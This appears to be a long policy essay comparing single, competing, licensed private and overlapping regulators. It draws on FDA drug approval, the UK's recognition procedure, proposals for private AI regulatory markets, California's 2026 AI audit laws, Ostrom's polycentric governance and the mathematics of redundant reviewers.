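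The FDA moved faster still in the pandemic. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, and again the agency had no domestic competitor. Baetjer is therefore right that funding without conditions gives an agency little reason to hurry, but the American experience does not support his claim that only competition can give it one.

### Accepting another country's approval

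A country can add some competition without creating a second agency by accepting drugs that trusted foreign regulators have approved. In 2015 the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Mike Lee introduced the RESULT Act, a bill to speed such drugs into the United States. Supporters argue that approval in a country like Germany or Japan should be good enough for Americans, and that a second full review mostly adds delay.

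*Japan’s PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports median approval times for 2024 that ranged from 290 days in Japan to 444 in Switzerland, with 356 in the United States and 430 in the European Union. Each of these agencies has a monopoly at home, so monopoly alone cannot explain why some are so much slower. The United States would probably gain less from foreign approvals now than in the early 1980s, when only 2 or 3 percent of new drugs reached Americans first, according to Olson. By 2024 companies were submitting at least half of their new drugs to the FDA before any of the other agencies in the comparison.

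Automatically accepting trusted agencies' approvals would let the most lenient agency decide. Suppose there are seven agencies, each passes 10 percent of dangerous drugs, and their mistakes are independent. A company that could try them all would get 52 percent of its dangerous drugs past at least one (1 − 0.9⁷). If it needed two approvals, that would fall to 15 percent. Real agencies mostly read the same trials, so their mistakes overlap and a company would gain less by trying them all. New Zealand has proposed requiring two approvals. *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* objects that this will save less time than accepting one.

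Britain has tried a more cautious version since January 2024. Under its International Recognition Procedure, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) can rely on the work of seven other regulators but still makes the final decision. It requires the foreign regulator's complete assessment, unredacted except for personal information, according to MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure*. Companies must also report any conflicting decisions by the other regulators, according to Citeline's *UK’s New International Recognition Procedure A ‘Win-Win’ For Stakeholders*, which makes it harder to use an approval in one country to hide a refusal in another.

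Simple cases go through Route A, which has a 60-day target, and others go through Route B, which has a 110-day target. Route A excludes several kinds of drug that would benefit most from a second look, such as the first drug to work in a new way, cell therapies and drugs with only conditional approval elsewhere.

The early results were modest. Wang, Zhang and Uddin, in *A Review of the UK's International Recognition Procedure*, counted 456 decisions by May 2025, covering only 25 new active substances. The 14 that used Route B took 184 days on average, and only three of them reached Britain before the European Union. Figures in the MHRA's *Quarter 1 2026-27* (2026) and its monthly data (MHRA, 2026) show that the procedure has since become faster.

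| Median days to a British decision | April–June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, Route A | 57 | 60 |
| Recognition, Route B | 104 | 109 |
| Full British review, new active substances | 162 | 86 |
| Full British review, established medicines | 196 | 200 |

Recognition clearly saves time for established medicines. Makers of generic drugs report a similar gain in a survey that Pharmacy Business describes, where 85 percent of applications based on an EU approval were finished in under three months. The advantage is less certain for new substances. In September the agency's own full review was faster than Route B, although a single month may include only a few drugs. The recognition times also leave out the months a company spends getting the foreign approval.

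The procedure has not brought a surge of new medicines either. The MHRA approved 921 products in the year to March 2026, up from 859, but the number of new medicines among them fell from 54 to 39. Companies decide where to launch based on prices and sales as well as the regulator.

Britain's experiment is a better test of sharing work than of competition. The foreign agencies do not replace the British regulator, and companies still pay it a fee, which was more than £68,000 at the launch. The regulator also wants at least half of new innovative drugs to go through its own full review, according to Citeline's *UK MHRA*. That is sensible even if it slows some approvals. If every country relied on the first approval, each drug would have only one reviewer, and probably nobody would catch that reviewer's mistakes.

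### The firm is the customer

Competition improves whatever the customer notices and pays for. Baetjer himself says that in his scheme the certifier's customer is the firm it certifies. The people at risk can influence the certifier only indirectly, by refusing to buy from firms that use a bad one, and only if they find out in time. But Grabowski and Wang point out that even trials with several thousand patients would normally miss a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, and no patient will detect it alone. Firms notice a certifier's speed and price at once, so certifiers would compete hard on both and face much less pressure to find rare dangers.

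The FDA's fees show that firms will pay even a monopoly regulator for speed. The drug industry opposed fees until they came with faster reviews. The 1992 law barred the FDA from spending the money on monitoring drugs for safety problems after they went on sale. Olson notes that the features that made the agency faster also created a potential conflict of interest, since regulators now had more reason to please the companies that paid.

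The market's defenders reply that liability can give the firm a reason to protect the people at risk. Suppose a stricter certifier would cost a firm $2 million more and prevent $10 million of harm. If customers would pay only $1 million extra for the safer product, the firm chooses the laxer certifier. But if that choice would also lead to $2 million in damages, the stricter certifier is worth $3 million to the firm, and it switches. Courts don't have to make the firm pay for all the harm, as long as the damages exceed the $1 million of extra cost that customers wouldn't cover.

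Insurers can strengthen this effect because they pay when things go wrong. Baetjer's best example is Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical goods and many other products. Insurance companies set it up to find out how dangerous their clients' products were. Its first backers therefore stood to lose money if it was too lenient, which is not true of a certifier that depends only on manufacturers' fees. Reputation can help too, if people can trace a failure to the certifier that missed it.

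These remedies are weakest for the largest harms. A firm cannot pay more than it owns, and insurers limit what they cover, so neither has a reason to consider losses beyond those limits. Reputation has little effect on a certifier that earns fees for years before its first disaster. The victims also may not be customers, since someone hurt by a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the company whose AI model the attacker used.

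Government could license the certifiers and remove those that miss dangers, as supporters of regulatory markets propose. That would give certifiers a reason to be strict even when customers could not judge them. But the licensing body would also be a monopoly, subject to the same weak oversight by voters that Baetjer criticizes.

The evidence from drugs supports the complaint about price, which here means delay, better than the complaint about quality. For years the FDA took far longer over reviews than it needed to, which harmed patients, and its funding gave it little reason to change. Deadlines and conditional funding then removed much of the delay without a competing regulator. None of these studies compares the accuracy of regulators with and without rivals, so they cannot show that a monopoly is worse at telling dangerous products from safe ones.

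## The case for licensed private regulators that compete to oversee AI companies

Licensing is one way to let private regulators compete without leaving safety standards to the firms that pay them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed a market in which AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator, and a regulator that missed the government's targets could lose its licence. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, both of which the scheme would regulate. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University.

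### Two gaps in ordinary regulation

Governments know roughly what they want from AI but often can't say how to test for it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to assess risks to public health and safety. But *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) points out that the Act does not define an acceptable level of risk or explain how to measure one. An international standard for managing AI systems has the same gap. A company that follows it must adopt a policy, assess impacts and keep records, but it chooses its own objectives and technical tests.

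Hadfield and Clark call this the technical deficit. They doubt that governments could fix it just by hiring more engineers, because public agencies rarely take the financial risks of inventing new technology. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, adds that most knowledge about frontier models is inside the companies that build them. A government can buy a car and crash-test it, but outside researchers can't afford to build a frontier model and experiment on it.

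Governments have mostly responded by leaving the details to private standards bodies, which creates what Hadfield and Clark call a democratic deficit. Most members of the committees that write the standards are engineers employed by the companies that will use them. Private standard-setting was acceptable in 1836, when the Franklin Institute wrote safety standards for steam boilers, because everyone agreed on the goal of preventing boiler explosions on riverboats. AI standards also deal with questions on which people disagree, such as what counts as fair treatment by a hiring program. The public often has to pay to read the standards, and Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on 14 AI standards.

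Both deficits may be smaller for catastrophic risks than for AI in general. Almost everyone agrees that a model should not help terrorists make biological weapons, much as they agreed about boilers. Elected governments must still decide how small the risk must be, and how much cost and delay to accept in reducing it. China's experience also suggests that a government can write precise tests quickly. Under a Chinese standard from 2024, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark reply that nobody yet knows how such tests affect the quality and cost of AI systems.

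### How the market would work

Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as their main example. Government would set a deadline for every frontier developer to contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A group of experts would license companies whose methods gave high confidence that a model did not make it easier for terrorists to produce dangerous toxins. The experts would at first judge each company's methods case by case, and could add specific measures as the science improved.

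Each licensed regulator would design its own tests and charge developers for them. It could also impose requirements on its clients and, with the government's authorisation, fine them. Hadfield and Clark hope the fees would attract investors and engineers to the work of inventing better tests, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

Developers could switch regulators, so the most lenient regulator would normally set the standard. The licence sets a minimum, so a developer can still pick the least demanding regulator, but only from those that meet the government's target. Hadfield and Clark therefore expect regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, not on how much safety they deliver.

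Licensing private regulators works only if the government can tell which ones miss the target. It probably can for self-driving cars, because accidents are common enough to count, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose a good regulator's clients have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a bad regulator's clients have a 1 percent chance. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would be 99 percent under the good regulator and 90 percent under the bad one. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, and to do that well it would need much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

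The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, writes rules for American securities brokers and can fine or expel them, while a federal agency approves its rules. But Hadfield notes that FINRA has a monopoly, although the 1938 law behind the system allowed for more than one such body. Its record is therefore evidence that private regulation is possible, but not that competition improves it.

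Private regulators could also hold licences in several countries. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven regulators check facial recognition systems for fairness. One country licenses all seven, another licenses regulators 1 to 6, and a third licenses regulators 4 to 7. A company that wants to sell in all three countries must choose regulator 4, 5 or 6, and may have to meet a different target in each country. A company that hires regulator 1 can sell in only two. Countries would not have to agree on one set of rules or accept a regulator they distrusted.

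### Too few clients, and too little supervision

Frontier AI may have too few companies for a market of private regulators. Hadfield and Clark admit that two or three developers would struggle to support competing regulators, since each regulator needs several clients. Having few clients also threatens a regulator's independence. If ten regulators split 1,000 clients equally and every client pays the same fee, losing one client costs a regulator 1 percent of its revenue. With five regulators and ten developers, it costs half. A regulator with only two clients would find it hard to fail either one's model.

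The small number of developers also weakens the argument that the scheme would reduce government's workload. Hadfield and Clark argue that government would find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 AI companies, but supervising five regulators instead of ten developers would save much less work.

They also accept that private regulators might help clients cheat in order to win business. To deter this, they would rely on the threat of losing the licence, and they expect rival regulators to expose any that cheat. Hadfield argues that regulatory capture is probably no more likely than with a public agency, because a private regulator that loses its licence loses all its clients and does not depend on politicians for its budget. But the threat has to be credible. Suppose that going easy on clients earns a regulator an extra $5 million a year, and its licence is worth $50 million.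 Leniency pays unless the government has more than a 10 percent chance each year of catching it and revoking the licence.

Assigning regulators to developers at random, as Anthropic suggests for evaluators when the stakes are high, would remove much of the incentive to please clients, but also much of the incentive to be cheaper or better than rivals. Creating that second incentive is the main reason for having a market.

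Governments have failed at this kind of supervision before. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight, and the FAA's underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They concede that a regulatory market would still need public money and technical expertise in government, though perhaps less of both. They also worry that politicians could overreact to an accident by dictating detailed rules. Private regulators would then have little to decide, and AI companies might stop cooperating with them.

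### A version that companies could choose to join

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version of the scheme. Dean Ball, then a fellow at the AI policy group Fathom, took much of his inspiration from Hadfield and Clark. A government commission would license private bodies to certify developers that met the bodies' safety standards and to audit those developers once a year. Certified developers would be immune from tort claims (lawsuits over injury or damage) when someone else caused the harm by misusing their models.

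Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a fraudster can't sue the phone company for carrying the call, and Ball thinks it would be just as unreasonable to hold a developer liable for whatever people do with its AI. He also objects that, without another system, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first safety standards. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims, who receive only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases.

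The immunity would not protect a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or cover harm from the developer's own use of its models. Claims under other laws, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws, could still go ahead. Ball suggests that legislators could restrict the immunity to smaller harms, for example those below $500 million in property damage.

Ball's main safeguard against a race to the bottom is a shared penalty. If the commission found that a private body had been negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and every developer the body had certified would lose its immunity. A careful company would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax regulator, because another client's disaster could expose it to lawsuits. This is a clever use of the companies' own interests, but the commission might hesitate to punish several innocent companies for one client's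 failure. Ball calls the penalty blunt and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct.

Because joining is optional, the value of the immunity limits how strict a private body can be. If immunity is worth $20 million a year to a developer, it will not join a body whose requirements cost $30 million. It might pay somewhat more than $20 million for the good reputation that Ball expects certification to bring. The immunity also gives developers less reason to choose a strict certifier, because they face less risk of paying damages. Victims of misuse would bear part of the cost, since they could no longer sue a certified developer for ordinary negligence.

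Ball would also give private bodies more freedom than Hadfield and Clark would. His commission would assess applicants' technical ability but would have no broad power to make rules. Legislators could set measurable targets later, when they had more data. This would let private bodies experiment, for example by specialising in models whose trained parameters anyone can download. But until legislators set those targets, private bodies would decide how much safety is enough, which is the democratic deficit that Hadfield and Clark want to fix.

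### Paying regulators to look

How government pays private regulators could matter as much as how it licenses them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this with 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, which reduce its profit by 1 unit but catch 60 percent of reckless companies. A regulator without good tests catches none. Companies see their regulator's choice before they act. They can always be careful, always be reckless, or be careful only when their regulator has good tests.

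The race for a prize tempts companies to be reckless. Suppose that skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Let the prize be worth 1 to a company that wins at the careful speed and 1.5 to one that wins at the reckless speed, and ignore the small cost of safety work. Two careful companies have equal chances of winning, so each expects 0.5. A reckless company always beats a careful one and expects 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, while its rival gets nothing. If both are reckless, each expects 0.3.

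The companies are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, like the neighbouring states that both chose lax rules. Bova and colleagues use the term "dilemma zone" for the combinations of risk and speed where companies choose to be reckless but society would prefer caution.

Good tests can lead companies to choose to be careful. In the model, when a regulator catches a reckless company, it slows that company to half the speed of a careful one. Against a careful rival, a reckless company then expects a payoff of about 0.44, less than the 0.5 it would get by being careful. Companies that know their regulator has good tests therefore behave well, and the regulator finds nothing wrong.

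That creates a problem if government pays only for results. Under what Bova and colleagues call bounty incentives, a regulator gets 1.2 units for catching unsafe conduct and nothing otherwise. Under vigilant incentives, it always gets 1.2 units, but the government takes the money back if it discovers unsafe conduct that the regulator missed. These are the regulator's expected profits under each scheme:

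| How companies behave | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, no tests | Vigilant, good tests | Vigilant, no tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always reckless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Careful only if the regulator has good tests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Good tests are the better choice only under vigilant incentives, and only when companies respond to them. A bounty never makes them worthwhile at this price. Raising the bounty above 1.67 units would make good tests profitable as long as companies were always reckless, but if companies learned to behave when watched, the regulator would soon have no violations to catch. Bova and colleagues add that a bounty could tempt regulators to invent or exaggerate violations.

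In simulations, regulators and companies copy whichever strategies earn more and occasionally try new ones. With bounties, regulators stop investing, and companies behave as they would without regulators. With vigilant incentives, many regulators invest, and recklessness falls in the dilemma zone. Some recklessness remains because when companies are always careful, a regulator can drop its tests and still collect the full 1.2 units. Companies can then be reckless again without being caught.

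The vigilant payment must cover the cost of good tests and allow for the fact that a poor regulator sometimes catches reckless companies. If a poor regulator catches a share *p* of them, the payment must exceed 1/(1 − *p*²), which is 1 when *p* is zero and 1.33 when *p* is one half. But a very large payment reduces welfare in the model, because regulators then slow down companies taking worthwhile risks.

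### What the model leaves out

In this model, a single government regulator with equally good tests makes companies safer than the regulatory market does. It never stops testing, so every company in the dilemma zone becomes careful. Bova and colleagues still favour the market, because the government regulator also punishes companies when society would gain from faster, riskier development. Private regulators mostly stop investing in those cases, because they can't deter the companies and so lose the payment.

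This preference for the market depends on a narrow measure of what is good for society. The basic model adds up the companies' gains and assumes that a disaster hurts only the company that causes it. If skipping safety work made companies four times as fast, then by that measure society would be better off skipping it whenever the risk of disaster was below 75 percent. At exactly 75 percent, companies would keep their gains only a quarter of the time but earn them four times as fast, so the two effects would cancel out. Most people would not accept such odds if the disaster could kill bystanders.

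Bova and colleagues also try a version in which disasters harm outsiders. When that harm is large enough, for example 20 percent of the benefit to society of having AI sooner, over-regulation is no longer an important concern. But over-regulation was their reason for preferring the market to a government regulator, and their comparison of the two omits harm to outsiders. Including it would probably favour the government regulator, at least if its tests were as good. The model therefore supports a single regulator more strongly for the worst risks from frontier AI than its general conclusion suggests.

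The companies in the model also can't choose a lenient regulator, because the model matches them with one. Bova and colleagues expect real AI companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably. They don't model collusion or capture. Vigilant incentives also require a government that can find at least some of the violations private regulators miss, so a public agency would have to keep watching AI companies itself. The model is good evidence against paying regulators only for the violations they find, but it can't show that regulators would stay honest while competing for clients.

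### What California enacted

California's legislators began with a plan close to Ball's and removed most of it. State senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, would have created independent panels of experts to devise safety standards, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*. The March 2025 draft would have given developers civil immunity for harm from an AI model if a private body chosen by the Attorney General had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025).

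By May a rebuttable presumption had replaced the immunity, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. Lawsuits would have been harder to win but still possible.

The bill changed again in January 2026, when it gained a state commission on AI standards and safety. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists Fathom, where Ball had been a fellow, as the bill's source. In the version the Senate passed, the commission would have designated independent verification organisations (IVOs) to "act as standards bodies", according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. A later draft had the commission write the standards itself. The California State Assembly describes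 two sets of standards, one for compliance with California law and a stricter one reflecting the best current practice.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text contains no immunity, no presumption of reasonable care and no commission. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs. Applicants must show that they are competent and explain which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that account for problems such as conflicts of interest, false statements and cybersecurity lapses.

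The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing or releasing an AI system. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This prevents a company from paying extra for a favourable report, but an IVO that wants repeat business still has a reason to please the company, which can hire someone else next time.

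An audit can also help a developer in court, though much less than under the early drafts. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. The developer can cite the audit to argue that it was careful, and the victim can argue that the audit missed the danger. Victims keep more of their rights than they would under Ball's plan, but developers have less reason to take part.

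On the same day, Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, which requires the same agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. Unregistered auditors can't conduct covered audits from that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. CIO Dive reports that the register comes with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared that California would add its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing.

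### A market in rules or in checking

Regulators can compete over the rules firms must follow, or only over who checks compliance. Hadfield and Clark propose competition over rules, within goals set by government. Private regulators would write different technical requirements, and each developer would have to follow those of the regulator it chose. Under Ball's plan, the private bodies would also set most of the safety standards.

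AB 1405 creates a market for compliance audits. The state has written the laws, and registered auditors assess whether companies have the controls to comply with them. Auditors might differ in how thoroughly they examine those controls, but they must all apply the same laws.

SB 813 allows slightly more competition over standards. IVOs can propose their own ways of measuring risk, and each must send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its standards and methods. Two IVOs might therefore test the same model differently, and a better method could spread if customers or courts came to trust it. But the law gives an IVO no power to make a developer fix a problem or delay a release. Developers can buy an expert opinion about their safety, which is useful but is not regulation in Hadfield and Clark's sense.

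The law also does not guarantee IVOs any customers. Developers may hire them to reassure business clients, to prepare for lawsuits or to meet an audit requirement elsewhere, such as the one in Illinois. IVOs do not have to report on their methods until at least 12 months after the state designates them. If the agency takes until the 2028 deadline to publish its criteria, the first reports will not arrive before 2029.

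## The case for several regulators with overlapping powers

A company that must satisfy several regulators gains nothing by finding a lenient one, so overlapping regulators avoid the main weakness of competing ones. Supporters also argue that one regulator can catch a danger that another misses, and that several regulators trying different rules will learn more than a single regulator would. Much of the theory comes from an old dispute about how to govern American cities.

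### Many governments in one city

In the 1950s many scholars thought American metropolitan areas had too many small governments with overlapping powers. They called this "organized chaos" and wanted one large government for each area. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) nicknamed that ideal "Gargantua" and suggested that the existing arrangement might be a polycentric system with an order of its own. Formally independent governments could still compete, sign contracts with one another and use central bodies to settle disputes, but research was needed to find out whether they did.

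In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) argued that overlapping powers need not mean duplicated work. The FBI, for example, does not necessarily do the same job as state and local police. But he set three conditions for an efficient polycentric system. Each unit of government must match the scale of the problem it handles, units must cooperate when joint work would benefit them all, and there must be some way to settle conflicts between them. He also admitted that the 1961 article had neglected the general rules that independent units need in order to adjust to one another.

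By the first condition, a state is too small to be the only regulator of a danger that crosses its borders. It could still be useful as one of several if a national law set a common minimum and courts settled disputes. The Clean Air Act works roughly this way.

### Two villages and the Chicago police

Elinor Ostrom tested the theory in the 1970s by studying the police, at a time when reformers wanted to merge small forces into large professional ones. In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, Ostrom and Whitaker compared Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, two poor, mostly black villages outside Chicago, with three neighbourhoods inside the city that were as similar as possible socially and economically. The match was imperfect, since 37 percent of the villagers surveyed lived in public housing and none of the Chicago residents did, but they expected this to lower the villagers'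 ratings of their police.

The two villages employed 19 and 11 police officers, many of them part-time and with little formal training. A full-time village officer earned about $400 a month, half what Chicago paid its newest patrolmen. Each village spent about $40,000 a year on its police, while Chicago spent over $500,000 in each of the three neighbourhoods.

Ostrom and Whitaker had no agreed measure of police output, so they surveyed about 500 residents. They asked what had happened to people, such as whether they had been victims of crime, and what people thought of the police. These are some of the results:

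| Percentage of residents who | Villages | Chicago neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Had not been a victim of crime in the past year | 75 | 74 |
| Did not stay at home for fear of crime | 58 | 45 |
| Said the police came within five minutes | 60 | 48 |
| Thought the police treated everyone equally | 46 | 18 |
| Thought the police did not take bribes | 37 | 21 |
| Thought the police responded very rapidly | 26 | 25 |

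The villages did about as well as Chicago on eight of the 15 measures and better on the other seven, for around 7 percent of the money. Some of the differences are based on few responses. For example, only 30 villagers and 44 Chicago residents reported how quickly the police came. The villages also relied on the county sheriff for investigations and laboratory work, so their budgets understate the cost of policing them.

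A small agency can serve its own people well partly at the expense of outsiders. One village had a reputation as a speed trap and until recently had paid for most of its police with traffic fines. Many of the drivers it fined were presumably passing through, so a survey of residents could not measure what the fines cost those drivers.

Other studies found much the same thing elsewhere. In white, middle-class areas, police forces that served fewer than 20,000 people provided more service than forces that served 200,000 to 450,000, at similar or lower cost. A comparison of 102 departments across the country also found no advantage in being larger. Shareable's *What Nobel Laureate Elinor Ostrom’s early work tells us* describes an analysis of a survey of 2,000 people in 109 cities, which found that larger cities spent more on the police but their residents did not rate the service any higher.

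This is good evidence that a bigger agency is not necessarily better. It is less informative about overlapping regulators, because the small forces mostly did not overlap. Ostrom and her colleagues later studied 80 metropolitan areas and found that two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. A villager had one patrol force and one detective agency, each suited to its task. That supports dividing regulation into tasks of different sizes, but it does not show that two agencies should check the same thing.

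Policing also shows how systems of overlapping agencies can fail. Forces across the United States adopted community policing, which Ostrom's findings seemed to favour. Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2015), in *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system*, report that later studies found it generally ineffective, and they blame the way federal, state and local forces dealt with one another. A working paper, *The Relevance of the Municipality Debate*, points to local and national institutions that did not fit together and to federal policies that created perverse incentives. A local agency can lose its main advantage, its closeness to the people it serves, if a larger agency gives it reasons to pursue other priorities.

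### From police to climate change

Elinor Ostrom later applied the theory to climate change in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010). She thought a climate treaty was necessary but argued that governments should not wait for one before acting. Cities and states could cut emissions at once, and often had their own reasons to, such as cleaner air or lower energy bills. The mayors of 1,026 American cities had already promised to cut emissions to at least 5 percent below their 1990 level. She acknowledged that local efforts had not yet greatly reduced world emissions.

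In Ostrom's account, cooperation depends heavily on trust. People accept a burden more readily if they believe that others share it and that officials enforce the rules fairly. Governing units therefore need to monitor one another, and Ostrom (2009), in *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, called for information networks and monitoring at all levels. Regulators that oversee the same AI company would similarly have to share test results and incident reports, or the company could give each of them conflicting information.

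Ostrom also concluded that polycentric systems "are not a panacea", and she listed what was going wrong. Strict rules in one place could push polluting factories to another, and inconsistent rules made it harder to sell new technology across jurisdictions. Some governments left the effort to others. In a review of 93 projects that earned credits for cutting emissions, most of the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each. Makers of refrigerants could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying a waste gas as from the refrigerants themselves, and some appear to have produced the gas mainly for the credits.

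Climate change is in one way an easier case than frontier AI, because cuts in emissions add up. If nine of ten equal polluters halve their emissions, the total falls by 45 percent even if the tenth does nothing. But if nine countries forbid the release of a dangerous AI model and the tenth lets its developer post it online for anyone to download, people in all ten are exposed. The nine have some influence over the developer only if it wants to sell to them.

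### A spare regulator

The engineering case for overlap is that a backup makes failure less likely. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau used this argument to attack the idea that a well-run government has no duplication. According to Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on how the American military buys weapons, Landau drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that unreliable parts can make a reliable system. Each extra part adds a fixed cost but reduces the chance that all of them fail by a constant factor. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, gives the example of a car's brakes. If each brake circuit fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, two circuits will both fail one time in a hundred, and three will all fail one time in a thousand.

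A system without backups can be fragile. A process with 100 steps that must all work, each 99 percent reliable, succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time. Duplication can also reveal mistakes that an organisation working alone would never notice. Acquisition Talk gives the example of SpaceX, whose rocket launches cost under $100 million when the military had been paying over $400 million. Until there was a second supplier, the military had no good way to tell that it was overpaying.

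But a spare regulator, unlike a spare brake, can also stop something that ought to go ahead. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz built a theory around this problem in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares two ways of organising fallible reviewers. In a hierarchy, which matches overlapping regulators, a project goes ahead only if both reviewers approve it. In a polyarchy, which matches competing regulators, a project that one reviewer rejects can still go to the other.

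Let *p* be the chance that one reviewer approves a product. Two independent reviewers both approve it with probability *p*², and at least one does with probability 2*p* − *p*². Requiring both approvals instead of either one therefore lowers the chance of approval by 2*p*(1 − *p*), for safe and dangerous products alike. An earlier version of the theory, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), gives the condition under which requiring both is better:

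*a* · *x*₁ · *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) < (1 − *a*) · *x*₂ · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)

Here *a* is the share of products that are safe, *x*₁ is the benefit of approving a safe one, and *x*₂ is the harm from approving a dangerous one. A reviewer approves a safe product with probability *p*₁ and a dangerous one with probability *p*₂. The left side measures the safe products lost, and the right side measures the harm avoided.

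If each regulator wrongly rejects 10 percent of safe products and wrongly approves 10 percent of dangerous ones, *p*₁ is 0.9 and *p*₂ is 0.1, so *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09 for both and cancels out. If one product in 100 is dangerous, requiring both regulators' approval is worthwhile only when a dangerous product does more than 99 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Many consumer products would not meet that condition, but an AI model that could help someone start a pandemic probably would.

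Under the formula, a single reviewer also does worse than one of the two-reviewer arrangements, unless all three tie. It approves a product with probability *p*, exactly halfway between *p*² (when both reviewers must approve) and 2*p* − *p*² (when either can), so its results are always the average of the results from those two arrangements. This ignores the cost of a second review and assumes that pooling expertise would not make a single regulator more accurate than each of the two that replace it.

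*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extends the analysis to committees that vote, which can reduce both kinds of error. If three independent reviewers each misjudge 10 percent of safe products and 10 percent of unsafe ones, and a product needs two approvals, the committee misjudges 2.8 percent of each (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Regulators with separate legal powers seldom vote on a product, since each can usually enforce its own law whatever the others think. A law could have them advise one decision-maker instead, but then they would no longer have overlapping powers.

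### When regulators make the same mistake

All of these gains shrink if the regulators tend to be wrong about the same products. Statisticians measure the tendency with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if one regulator's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's and 1 if they always err together. For two regulators that each miss a dangerous product with probability *p*, the chance that both miss it is

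*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance that both regulators err if their errors are independent, and the second is the extra chance of a shared mistake. With *p* at 10 percent and *r* at 0.5, the chance that both err is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 percent. The chance that at least one errs is 2*p* minus 5.5 percent, or 14.5 percent. The same calculation applies to safe products that regulators wrongly block.

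| Correlation of mistakes | Both must approve: false approvals | Both must approve: false rejections | Either is enough: false approvals | Either is enough: false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% | 19% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If two regulators' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, requiring both to approve a product prevents half as many false approvals as it would if their mistakes were independent. It also blocks fewer additional safe products, so the balance between benefit and harm stays the same. But the second review costs just as much, which makes it harder to justify.

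Adding more regulators does little about a weakness they all share. NASA's *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states that no number of backups can make total failure less likely than a single event that disables them all. Suppose 4 percent of dangerous AI models can pass every test that regulators know how to run, and each regulator independently misses another 6 percent, for a total of 10 percent. Two regulators would then both miss about 4.4 percent of dangerous models, and three would all miss about 4.0 percent. The third regulator would add another queue and almost no safety, but a new kind of test could catch some of the 4 percent that all of them miss.

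Legally independent regulators may still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same data, hire from the same small group of experts, or trust one another's conclusions, as foreign aviation authorities did when they accepted American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two AI regulators that relied on a developer's own tests would probably make highly correlated errors, even if they worked for different governments.

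### Learning from different rules

Several regulators may also find good rules sooner. Suppose each of five possible ways to test AI models has a 30 percent chance of working well, independently of the others. A regulator that can try only one has a 30 percent chance of success. If five regulators each try a different one, the chance that at least one works is 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵). The other regulators can then copy it if they can tell which one worked.

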